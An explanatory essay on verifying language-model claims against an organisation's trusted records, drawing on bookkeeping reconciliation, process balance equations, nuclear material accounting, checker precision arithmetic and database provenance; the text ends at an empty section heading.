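# Checking AI claims against an organisation's own records

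## What a check against records is, and why fluent text needs one

A record check compares a statement written by a language model with data that an organisation already keeps and treats as correct. Suppose an online shop answers its customers with a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A customer asks about a returned pair of shoes, and the model writes, "your refund of €120 was sent on 3 May". If the shop's payment ledger shows a refund of €120 to that customer on 3 May, it supports the message. If the entry shows €102 or 13 May instead, it contradicts the message. If the shop pays some refunds as vouchers and tracks those in a different system, the ledger may not cover this refund at all.

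From here on, a claim is one statement in a model's output that can be true or false on its own, and the ledger is a trusted record, such as a hospital's patient records or a company's logs of what software has done on its behalf. The method is attractive because nobody has to settle whether the model is reliable in general or how it produced the claim. Someone only has to check the ledger, though much of the difficulty is in finding the right information there.

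### From a sentence to a verdict

The check begins by splitting the text into claims. The refund message contains at least three: the shop sent a refund, the amount was €120, and the date was 3 May. The amount can be right and the date wrong, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which. Splitting matters more as texts get longer. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used summaries of news articles to compare a checker that their company sells with a single model that read each summary whole. Their checker got 15 summaries right that the single model got wrong, and 8 of those depended on reading one sentence at a time to isolate one wrong detail.

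Then the program has to find the relevant record. The customer may have two accounts, or three refunds in the same week, so a name is often not enough to identify the right record, though an order number usually is.

The next step, binding, matches each value in the claim to the right record and the right field. A single refund can have one date when a clerk approved it, another when the bank sent it and a third when it arrived. The amount can be the figure before or after deducting a return fee. A program that merely searches the customer's records for "120" may find that number in the original order total and pass the message, even though the shop refunded only €105.

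The comparison can be exact or loose. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which presents the software company FlowX's approach, describes a mechanism that matches extracted values against a source either exactly or loosely, checks arithmetic across fields (for instance, that line items add up to the total), and combines the results into a weighted score with a threshold for abstaining. Loose matching correctly accepts "€120" for "120.00 EUR", but it may also accept €102 for €120. Exact matching can instead reject values that agree. Hobbs and Hinson included a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. Over 29,320 test claims, the rule rejected 107 that the source supported and caught 29 that the source did not support.

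A mismatch that nobody has yet explained is a discrepancy, which is not necessarily an error by the model. The ledger may post payments overnight, for example, so a refund sent this morning won't appear until tomorrow. The shop can hold the message back, replace its figure with the ledger's, pass the case to a clerk or only log the discrepancy. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong message would do compared with a late one.

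### Reconciliation, provenance and self-consistency

Accountants have long done a similar check, called reconciliation. They take two separately kept accounts of the same thing, such as a firm's cash book and its bank statement, and explain every difference between them. Many differences are innocent, such as a cheque that has not cleared or a bank fee that the firm has not yet booked. The procedure is useful because the accounts are kept separately. For the shop, the model's message is one account and the ledger is the other, although the two are hardly separate if the model composed the message by reading the ledger.

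Provenance systems compare a claim with its origin. Provenance is information about where data came from and what was done to it, and lineage is the chain of datasets and processing steps a value passed through. A provenance trail for the refund message might show that the model took €120 from the order table and never queried the payment table, which would be a reason for suspicion even if the figure were right. But a perfect trail to the payment table would not correct a wrong entry there.

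In self-consistency methods, which come from machine learning, an engineer asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. This can be used even for claims on which no record exists. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on consistency and other criteria. Across 22 questions, it found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. It also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. Repeating a question may not reveal that error, since a model can return the same outdated figure every day.

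### Why fluent text hides its errors

A language model builds sentences from likely words, whether or not the figures in them have any basis. The refund message with €210 in place of €120 is just as grammatical, polite and specific. A person's wording tends to reveal more about whether they have checked. A clerk who has not looked up the refund will probably write that it "should be with you soon".

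Hobbs and Hinson observe that well-organised text used to suggest that someone had done the work. They describe a mistake of their own, in which an AI drafted an outreach message that gave a lawyer credit for an appeal when he had only written about the ruling. Because it read naturally, they sent it unchecked, and their checker flagged the error only afterwards. The same kind of mistake has had worse consequences for lawyers. In a 2025 case that Hobbs and Hinson also cite, a US federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool proved fictitious, which a search of a case database would have revealed.

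Experiments support the suspicion that readers judge answers by their prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's actual accuracy and with its internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which ordinary users never see. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation, at three levels each. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants'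 estimates moved closer to that confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old. The researchers also chose questions to spread the models' confidence evenly, which left accuracy between 50% and 63%, so the size of the overestimate may not carry over to a stronger model on easier work. There is less reason to expect the effect of length to change with newer models, because it comes from how readers judge answers.

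*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn with practice which assistant to believe. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers prompted each group's assistant to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. A conversation also swayed participants substantially more than a hint that only named an answer.

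The questions were deliberately hard. In a pretest with two options per question, people got 47% right, which is about chance, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant's answers against. A customer reading about a refund is in much the same position because they can't see the ledger. Prompt access to the correct answer helped participants, and a record check is one way to provide it.

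Asking the model to explain its answer is a doubtful substitute for a record check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of the answers a user judged correct that are in fact incorrect. Participants who saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, accepted more answers as correct. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. Tone also affects trust. Earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that hedged phrasing lowers trust and confident phrasing inflates it, even for wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) expresses the resulting risk as the probability that a person relies on a confidently worded answer, multiplied by the model's rate of overconfidence. Better-informed readers would lower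 that probability. A record check removes some of the wrong answers before anyone relies on them, without requiring readers to change.

### Errors with the source in hand

Models make unsupported claims even when they are given the source document. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting such claims, runs a public leaderboard that tests models for this. Each model receives more than 7,700 articles, on subjects from sport to medicine and law, and is told to summarise each one using only the information in it. A detection model then scores every summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the field's word for content without a basis in the source.

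Hobbs and Hinson report that, in the leaderboard's table of 22 October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

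These are percentages of summaries, not of claims. If a summary contains ten claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, about 9.6% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim. A leaderboard rate near 10% could therefore correspond to a rate near 1% per claim, and a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to fail. The detection model also makes mistakes, which affect the rates. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, and finds higher rates on longer and more technical texts. The rates don't predict how often a one-line refund message will be wrong, but they do show that supplying the right document is not enough to prevent unsupported claims.

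### Measuring a check

A checker also makes two kinds of mistake, and a single overall accuracy figure may not show which kind it makes. Hobbs and Hinson tested their checker on 16,371 claims from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which people marked content that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The counts below are approximate and calculated from their reported rates, with "wrong" meaning unsupported by the source.

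| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,152 | 117 | 1,269 |
| Correct claims | 2,280 | 12,822 | 15,102 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that a check flags, here 1,152 of 1,269, or 91%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 2,280 of 15,102, or 15%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. It is only 34% here, so about two out of three flagged claims a clerk reviews would be correct. Precision is this low because correct claims outnumbered wrong ones by almost twelve to one.

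Many checkers produce a score instead of a verdict, so somebody has to choose the cut-off for flagging a claim. Flagging claims at a lower level of suspicion catches more wrong ones but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the checker scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A manager cannot work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect on a given day.

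Coverage is the share of claims for which the records contain relevant information. It is rarely an issue in benchmarks such as RAGTruth, which supply a source for every claim, but in an organisation it can matter more than the quality of the checker. If the shop's records cover 60% of the claims in its messages, and errors are spread evenly across all claims, a checker with 91% sensitivity on the covered claims will catch about 55% of all errors.

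### Four conditions

A record check can only work if the record is true. Suppose the ledger shows a refund of €120 on 3 May, but the bank rejected the transfer and nobody posted the reversal. If an AI claims that the customer was refunded, the check will return "supported" even though the customer hasn't received the money.

The record must also be independent of the claim, meaning that the two have no common source of error. If a clerk typed €120 instead of €102 into the returns form, and both the ledger and the model take the figure from that form, they will agree on the wrong amount. The problem is worse when the model writes the ledger entries, because the check then compares the model's output with more of its own output.

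What a missing entry means depends on how complete the records are. If a shop's ledger holds every refund, a missing entry contradicts a message saying that a refund was made. But if the ledger omits vouchers, the refund may have been a voucher, so the missing entry doesn't settle whether the message is true. An organisation that doesn't know whether its ledger is complete cannot tell a false claim from an unrecorded payment.

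Finally, someone has to act on the discrepancy. Hobbs and Hinson warn that flagging true statements wastes experts' time and "teaches people to ignore the checker", so they designed their checker to count evidence against a claim only when two of the models it uses agree. As a result, on a sample of 2,992 claims, it caught fewer unsupported claims than the strictest of those models did alone. Some institutions would rather give the duty to a person. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a human verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. The shop also needs someone in that role, with the authority to stop the refund message before it goes out.

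## Which errors a reconciliation can detect in principle

A reconciliation compares figures that should agree, so it can only reveal errors that make them disagree. An organisation can therefore work out, before running any experiment, which errors a given check will miss. Bookkeepers have known about some of these errors for centuries, and engineers and nuclear inspectors have since worked out the mathematics.

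### Books that balance

In double-entry bookkeeping, a business records every transaction at least twice, because value that arrives in one place must have come from another. It keeps a separate account for each thing it wants to track, such as money in the bank, sales or rent. Every account has a left side, called debit, and a right side, called credit. A debit to the bank account means the business has more money there, and a credit means it has less. Expenses also go on the debit side, while sales, debts and the owner's investment go on the credit side. In each transaction, total debits must equal total credits.

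Suppose the shop with the €120 refund has just opened, and its first month contains five transactions.

| Transaction | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner puts in money | Bank 5,000 | Owner's capital 5,000 |
| The shop buys shoes, to pay for later | Purchases 2,000 | Suppliers 2,000 |
| Customers pay for shoes | Bank 1,500 | Sales 1,500 |
| The shop refunds a customer | Refunds 120 | Bank 120 |
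| The shop pays its rent | Rent 600 | Bank 600 |

At the end of the month, the bookkeeper calculates each account's balance and lists them all in a trial balance. Luca Pacioli described something close to this in 1494.

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5,780 | |
| Purchases | 2,000 | |
| Refunds | 120 | |
| Rent | 600 | |
| Owner's capital | | 5,000 |
| Suppliers | | 2,000 |
| Sales | | 1,500 |
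| Total | 8,500 | 8,500 |

If the totals differ, somebody has made a mistake, and the size of the difference can be a clue to the cause. Suppose the bookkeeper records €120 leaving the bank account but types €102 under refunds. The debit column is then €18 short. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a difference of 18 suggests a swap. It doesn't prove one, because one in nine whole numbers is a multiple of nine anyway.

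Modern accounting software usually rejects an entry whose debits and credits differ. A bookkeeper who doesn't know which side is wrong can then post the difference to a suspense account, where it stays visible until someone explains it. ACCA's *Suspense accounts and error correction*, a guide for trainee accountants, describes a suspense account as a temporary holding account.

### Errors that leave the totals equal

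Equal totals in a trial balance prove only that the debits match the credits. *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, part of a syllabus from the English exam board AQA, lists six kinds of error that a trial balance does not reveal. Comparing the records with a bank statement, which someone outside the business compiles, reveals some of them.

| Error | Example in the shop's books | Does the bank statement reveal it? |
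|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody records the €120 refund | Yes: it lists a payment that the books lack |
| Wrong original amount | The refund appears as €102 on both sides | Yes: €120 left the bank |
| Reversed entry | The refund appears as money coming in | Yes: the books show €240 too much in the bank |
| Wrong account of the right type | Rent appears as electricity | No |
| Wrong type of account | A repair appears as new equipment | No |
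| Compensating errors | Rent and sales are both €50 too high | No, unless one of the errors is in the bank account |

The three clear yeses depend on money having passed through the bank. ACCA's example of a reversed entry is a purchase on credit that the bookkeeper enters as if the business had returned goods to the supplier. No money has moved yet, so the bank statement has no matching entry to check. In a longer exercise, ACCA describes Michelle, who runs a small business and mistakenly records $8,980 of returned goods as a new sale. Her customers now appear to owe $17,960 too much, because the entry adds a sale that never happened and leaves out a return that did. Her columns still balance, and the error doesn't appear on her bank statement, but a customer's own accounts would expose it at once. Michelle does find a $120 payment on her bank statement that she doesn't recognise, which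 turns out to be for an IT subscription.

A company's books and its bank statement nearly always show different balances, so the accountant has to explain the difference. In the worked example in Penn State's *3.1 Bank Reconciliation*, a plumbing company's books show $32,760 in the bank and the bank's statement shows $77,040. The accountant first corrects the bank's figure by adding a $34,300 deposit that arrived after hours, subtracting $19,620 in cheques that recipients have not yet cashed, and adding back another customer's $320 cheque that the bank deducted by mistake. The accountant then corrects the company's books, which omit $61,800 that the bank collected for the company, a customer's bounced cheque for $2,200 and an $80 service charge, and record a $2,000 cheque as $1,760. After these corrections, both balances are $92,040.

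The initial gap was $44,280, and the one wrong amount in the company's books accounted for $240 of it. An accountant who had stopped after explaining the large items would have missed it. (The textbook has a slip of its own. Its text description of the first correcting entry debits $61,000 against credits of $61,800, which a trial balance would catch.)

Many automatic checks on AI output work like a trial balance, testing whether figures agree with each other. FlowX describes a check that an invoice's line items add up to its total. This catches a model that gets one figure wrong, but misses one that invents an entire invoice with correct arithmetic. The same limit applies when researchers test whether models can keep ledgers that balance. Detecting an invented invoice requires evidence from outside it, such as a delivery note or a payment.

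### Balance equations

The same reasoning applies to any set of measurements that must add up. Tamhane and Mah (1985) reviewed the statistical methods for chemical plants in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*. When a plant is running steadily, the flow into a junction must equal the flow out, but the meter readings never quite balance.

Let x be the list of true flows and y the list of measured ones. The matrix A contains one row per balance equation, with +1 for each flow in, −1 for each flow out and 0 for flows that the equation doesn't involve. The true flows satisfy Ax = 0. The measurements contain errors e, so y = x + e, and putting them into the equations gives the residual:

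r = Ay = Ax + Ae = Ae

The true flows cancel out, so the residual depends only on the errors. An engineer can therefore run this check without knowing the true values.

Suppose the errors average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, which contains the typical size of each meter's error and the extent to which the errors move together. Then the residual also averages zero, and its covariance is V = AΣAᵀ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the quantity

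T = rᵀV⁻¹r

follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom per independent equation. T expresses how large the residuals are compared with ordinary measurement noise. For a single equation, healthy meters push T above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so an engineer who can live with that many false alarms investigates whenever T exceeds 3.84.

Suppose a fault adds an error d to the measurements. The residual r changes from Ay to Ay + Ad. If Ad = 0, the residual is the same as it would be without the fault, so no test on r can detect the error. The set of all such errors is the null space of A. With n measurements and p independent equations, it has n − p dimensions, so when there are few equations and many measurements, many different errors are undetectable.

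A pipe that splits in two illustrates this. The inlet carries 100 units an hour and the outlets carry 60 and 40, so the equation is inlet − outlet 1 − outlet 2 = 0. The three meters have independent errors, with standard errors of 2, 1 and 2, so the variance of the residual r is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, and T is r²/9.

| Situation | Inlet | Outlet 1 | Outlet 2 | r | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 101 | 59 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 |
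| Outlet 1 reads 10 too low | 101 | 49 | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| Inlet and outlet 1 both read 10 too high | 111 | 69 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Outlet 1 reads 10 too high, outlet 2 reads 10 too low | 101 | 69 | 30 | 2 | 0.4 |

The test easily detects the single faulty meter but misses both double faults, even though the errors in each are just as large. In bookkeeping, equal errors on the inlet and an outlet correspond to entering a wrong amount on both sides of the ledger, and an error that moves 10 units between the outlets corresponds to posting an expense to the wrong account.

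A second meter on outlet 1, with a standard error of 1, adds the equation that the two meters on that pipe should agree. If it reads 60 while the first reads 69, the difference is more than six standard errors, which exposes both double faults. An equal error on the inlet and outlet 2 would still go undetected, because the new meter measures neither. If the second meter were only a control-room screen repeating the first one's reading, it would also show 69, and comparing the two would reveal nothing.

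Tamhane and Mah work through a more realistic case, a process unit with two streams in and two out. The total flow passes its test, with an imbalance of only 0.625 standard errors. But each stream contains three chemical components in known proportions, and each component must balance too. The same four readings fail when the three component balances are tested together, because T = 8.455 exceeds the 5% limit of 7.815 for three equations.

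None of the three component balances looks suspicious by itself, but the pattern across them does. The fourth stream has by far the noisiest meter, and an error there would disturb the three components in the ratio 7 : 1 : 2. The actual imbalances were about 0.067, 0.006 and 0.057, so the third is roughly three times as large as that ratio would allow. Tamhane and Mah trace the failure to the second and third meters, whose errors nearly cancel in each separate balance.

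Tamhane and Mah could name suspects only because they had several equations. With the total balance alone, all four meters receive the same score, so the data can't distinguish a faulty meter from a healthy one. A simple record check also has only one equation, so when it finds a mismatch, either the claim or the record could be wrong. Even with three equations, Tamhane and Mah leave the final decision to an engineer who knows the plant.

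### Material that disappears slowly

The shop's ledger contains exact amounts, so any unexplained difference deserves attention. Nuclear plants that process powders and liquids have to tolerate some. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, defines the material unaccounted for over a period as

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

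The answer should be zero for a plant that handles only countable items, and anything else suggests a problem such as an accounting mistake. The IAEA expects a non-zero answer for a plant that handles material in bulk, because every term comes from an imperfect measurement and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore compare the result with its standard error, σ, which combines the uncertainties of all four terms.

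A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg, ships 7,420 kg and ends with 250 kg has 30 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, so σ is about 75 kg, and measurement error could easily account for the missing 30 kg.

The size of theft that a nuclear plant's accounts can reveal depends on σ, the standard deviation of the measurement error in the material balance. Burr, Bonner and colleagues give the standard calculation in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. If the plant has lost nothing, the balance exceeds 1.65σ only 5% of the time, so inspectors who accept that false alarm rate set the alarm there. If the true loss is exactly 1.65σ, measurement error is as likely to push the balance below the threshold as above it, so the alarm goes off only half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm,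 the loss must be another 1.65σ larger, or 3.3σ in all.

At a large plant, even the smallest detectable loss can be very large. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) recounts a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With one stocktake a year and 1% uncertainty, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA's goal was to detect 8 kg. An 8 kg theft would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Measurement has improved since 1990, but Burr and colleagues still write that high-throughput plants typically cannot reach 95% detection of 8 kg over a year.

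More frequent checks make some thefts easier to detect and others harder. A smaller plant's monthly balance might have a standard error of 10 kg, with independent errors from month to month. The standard error for the year is then √12 × 10, or about 35 kg. The inspectors want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. A single annual test can use a threshold of 1.65 standard errors, but twelve monthly tests create twelve chances of a false alarm, so each needs a threshold of 2.63. If somebody takes 60 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm is as follows.

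| How the 60 kg goes missing | One annual test | Twelve monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 53% | over 99% |
| 5 kg every month | 53% | 18% |

Each monthly loss of 5 kg is half a standard error, so a test of a single month is unlikely to detect it. Inspectors can do better by combining evidence across months. In Page's test, one of the methods Burr and colleagues describe, inspectors keep a running score. Each month they add the balance, measured in standard errors, subtract a fixed allowance, and reset the score to zero if it is negative. Burr and colleagues suggest running two versions of the test, one with a small allowance and a high alarm level for slow losses, and one with a large allowance and a low alarm level for sudden losses.

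In a running total over n months, a steady loss grows in proportion to n, while independent random errors grow only with √n, so the loss eventually stands out. But a badly calibrated scale errs in the same direction every month, so its error grows as fast as the loss and waiting longer doesn't separate them. Even when accounts do reveal a loss, they can reveal it late. Lyman says a leak at the British plant Thorp went unnoticed for eight months.

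Loose matching in a record check also lets errors through. If the shop's checker ignores differences below €1 and the model understates every refund by 50 cents, each message passes. After 10,000 messages, the total is €5,000 too low. Comparing the month's total with the ledger would reveal the error with almost no effort.

All this assumes that nobody has falsified the records. Burr and colleagues note that a plant's operator could remove material and alter the records to match, so inspectors remeasure a sample of the operator's items with their own instruments. A common rule is to investigate when the two measurements differ by more than three standard errors, which measurement error alone would cause about 0.3% of the time.

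### What agreement is worth

A record check is a very small balance equation: claim − record = 0. The errors in its null space are those that affect the claim and the record equally. How much agreement should reassure anyone therefore depends on how often the two are wrong in the same way, and Bayes' rule turns this into a number:

odds that the claim is right after agreement = odds before × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong)

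P(agree | right) is the chance that the record agrees with a claim that is right, and P(agree | wrong) is the chance that it agrees with one that is wrong. Agreement is strong evidence that a claim is right only if P(agree | wrong) is much smaller than P(agree | right).

Suppose 97% of the model's refund amounts are right, so the odds that a given amount is right are about 32 to 1. Suppose also that the ledger agrees with a right amount 95% of the time, because some entries are late or mistyped. A wrong amount agrees only if the ledger contains the same wrong amount. If 5% of entries are wrong, and one in a hundred of those matches the model's error, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Agreement is therefore 0.95 / 0.0005 = 1,900 times as likely for a right amount as for a wrong one. Multiplying the original odds by 1,900 gives about 61,000 to 1, so only about one in 61,000 amounts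 that agree with the ledger is wrong.

That result depends heavily on the model's errors being independent of the ledger's. If some of the model's errors come from a source that also feeds the ledger, like the mistyped returns form described earlier, the model and the ledger will match every time and the reconciliation will miss those errors.

| Source of the model's errors | P(agree given wrong) | Ratio | Chance that an agreeing claim is wrong |
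|---|---|---|---|
| None shared with the ledger | 0.0005 | 1,900 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100 shared | 0.0105 | 91 | 0.03% |
| Half shared | 0.50 | 1.9 | 1.6% |
| Record copied from the model's output | same as for right claims | 1 | 3% |

If the records share one in a hundred of the AI's errors, a wrong claim is about twenty times as likely to pass the check as it would be if they shared none. If they share half, the check removes less than half of the original 3% risk that a claim is wrong, although it still returns "supported" for nearly every claim.

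In the last row, a model wrote "refunded €120" in the case notes last week, and this week it reads the notes and tells the customer the same. The notes match the message whether or not the shop sent the money, so both chances in the formula are equal, the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. This is true however official the notes look and however many systems have copied them.

Several records together can provide stronger evidence than one, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the records err independently. A dashboard and a monthly report that both draw on the same ledger count as one record.

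### How many alarms are real

Strictly, 246 kg is the loss that would set off the alarm 95% of the time. Lyman describes it as the loss needed to conclude "with 95% certainty" that a diversion had occurred, but how certain an alarm should make anyone also depends on how common diversions are. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI claims.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 claims, of which 3% are wrong. Its checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

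| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Right claims | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

The checker catches most of the errors, but only 24 of its 121 alarms are real, a precision of 20%. If each alarm takes a clerk five minutes, the review takes about ten hours, or 25 minutes for each error found. The share of wrong claims falls from 3% to 0.7% among those that pass the check.

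With p for the share of claims that are wrong, s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When errors are rare, improving sensitivity hardly affects precision. A checker that caught all 30 wrong claims would still have a precision of only 24%. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% instead would raise precision to 33%, and a rate of about 2.5% would make half the alarms real. Many of the false alarms will be timing differences like those in the plumbing company's accounts, so fixing the timing of the records may help more than buying a more sensitive checker.

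When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the checker's alarms are false. If only 1% of claims are wrong, the same checker raises 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, or about 12 false alarms for every true one.

The company could run a second check on the flagged claims and act only on those that both checks flag. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 19 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, which raises precision to 66%. However, the two checks together would catch 64% of the wrong claims instead of 80%. If the second check uses the same late ledger as the first, it will repeat many of the same false alarms and help the clerk little.

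Low precision can be acceptable where a missed error would be catastrophic. Lyman argued that nuclear inspectors should tolerate more false alarms for a better chance of detecting theft, much as airline passengers had accepted stricter screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A shop has less reason to delay 97 correct refund messages to stop 24 wrong ones, unless the wrong ones are expensive.

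## Provenance and lineage: what a trace to a source proves

A clerk has to trace each figure to its source to find out which side of a discrepancy is wrong and how the error got in. Database researchers have defined precisely what such a trace can contain. Their definitions also help us judge a newer kind of trace, the citations that language models attach to their answers.

### Tracing a query result

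Suppose the shop keeps one table of orders and another of refunds. The letters are labels for the rows.

| Row | Order | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| a | 501 | Ana |
| b | 502 | Ana |
| c | 503 | Ben |

| Row | Order | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| x | 501 | €120 |
| y | 502 | €120 |
| z | 503 | €45 |

A query looks up which customers received refunds and for how much. The database matches each order to the refund with the same order number, keeps the customer and the amount, and drops duplicates. It returns two rows, "Ana, €120" and "Ben, €45".

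*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) describes three main kinds of provenance for such a result. Why-provenance lists the sets of input rows that are each enough to produce it. For "Ana, €120" these are {a, x} and {b, y}. Where-provenance identifies the cells from which the database copied a value, so the €120 comes from the refund column of rows x and y. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced both. How-provenance also records how the rows combined, and its standard form comes from *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007).

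They write how-provenance as a polynomial in the row labels. Multiplication means that the query used rows together, and addition means that there were alternative ways to reach the result:

Ana, €120: ax + by

Ben, €45: cz

Coefficients count derivations, and exponents count how many times a derivation uses a row. Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* gives the example 2r² + rs, which describes a result with three derivations. Two of them use row r twice, and the third uses r and s once each.

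The polynomial is useful because a user can answer many questions with it by assigning a value to every row and choosing what "+" and "×" mean. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) lists several such uses, including finding the number of derivations, the confidence in a result and the security clearance a reader needs. The examples below apply these to Ana's €120.

| Question | Row values | "+" | "×" | Answer |
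|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | All 1 | Add | Multiply | 2 |
| Does the result survive without row x? | x false, the rest true | Or | And | Yes |
| How confident is the best derivation? | x 0.9, y 0.6, the rest 1 | Take the higher | Multiply | 0.9 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | x secret, the rest public | Take the lower | Take the higher | Public |

The second question matters for record checks because a query can return a matching result from the wrong row. Suppose the model tells Ana that the shop refunded €120 for order 502, and the checker runs this query without the order number. If row y were missing, the query would still return "Ana, €120" because of row x, and the checker would support a refund that the shop never made. The polynomial would shrink to ax, which shows that the evidence concerns a different order.

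Some claims are harder to trace. The total of all refunds, €285, depends on every row in the refund table, but *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) points out that basic polynomials don't capture aggregation, so researchers have had to extend them. The claim "we have not refunded this order" is harder still to trace, even when it is true, because it depends on the absence of a refund row, and there is no row to point to. A query for orders without a refund needs the difference operation, and according to *Data Flow Control* (2026), provenance polynomials still have no universally accepted form for difference.

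### From a figure in a report to the jobs behind it

Most figures in a business pass through several programs before anyone reads them, so a single database can't trace them all the way. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for provenance called PROV. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a table or a figure in a report. An activity, such as one run of a program, happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity. Standard relations such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasAssociatedWith" connect them.

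Lineage systems collect this information automatically. Whenever a job starts or finishes, it sends a message with its name, the time, the datasets it read and the datasets it wrote. OpenLineage is an open standard for such messages. A lineage system can join these messages to draw the whole chain behind a figure. The chain behind the shop's monthly refund report might look like this.

| Job | Reads | Writes |
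|---|---|---|
| Export | Payment ledger | Refunds in original currency |
| Convert | Refunds in original currency, exchange rates | Refunds in euros |
| Add up | Refunds in euros | Monthly totals |
| Publish | Monthly totals | May report |

Suppose the May report lists refunds of €19,000, but only €18,400 left the bank. A clerk traces the figure back to its source. The exported table matches the ledger, with refunds of €6,900 and £10,000. The table in euros is €600 too high, so the error arose in the conversion. The conversion program works correctly, but the exchange-rate table still contains an old rate of €1.21 to the pound instead of €1.15. The clerk can then trace forwards from the exchange-rate table to find every other report that used the old rate.

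### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A trace is worth little if someone can edit it afterwards. Engineers protect logs with hash functions, which turn any text into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. In a hash chain, a program computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all earlier entries. A toy rule for a log of refunds might multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new refund amount and keep the last two digits.

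| Refund | Hash | Hash if someone changes the first refund to €102 |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | 20 | 02 |
| €45 | 85 | 59 |
| €80 | 75 | 93 |

An auditor who wrote down the final hash, 75, can tell that something has changed. A forger could beat the toy rule by changing €120 to €220, which leaves every hash the same. SHA-256, a real hash function, produces 256-bit numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A digital signature adds evidence of authorship. The writer signs an entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

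A shop that controls the whole log could change an old entry and recompute every later hash, so it has to give the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as the auditor. Even then, the log shows only that nobody altered an entry after that handover. If a clerk typed €102 instead of €120, the chain will preserve the error, and the clerk's valid signature will make the entry look more trustworthy than it is. An append-only log also can't reveal a refund that nobody entered.

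### Where traces fail

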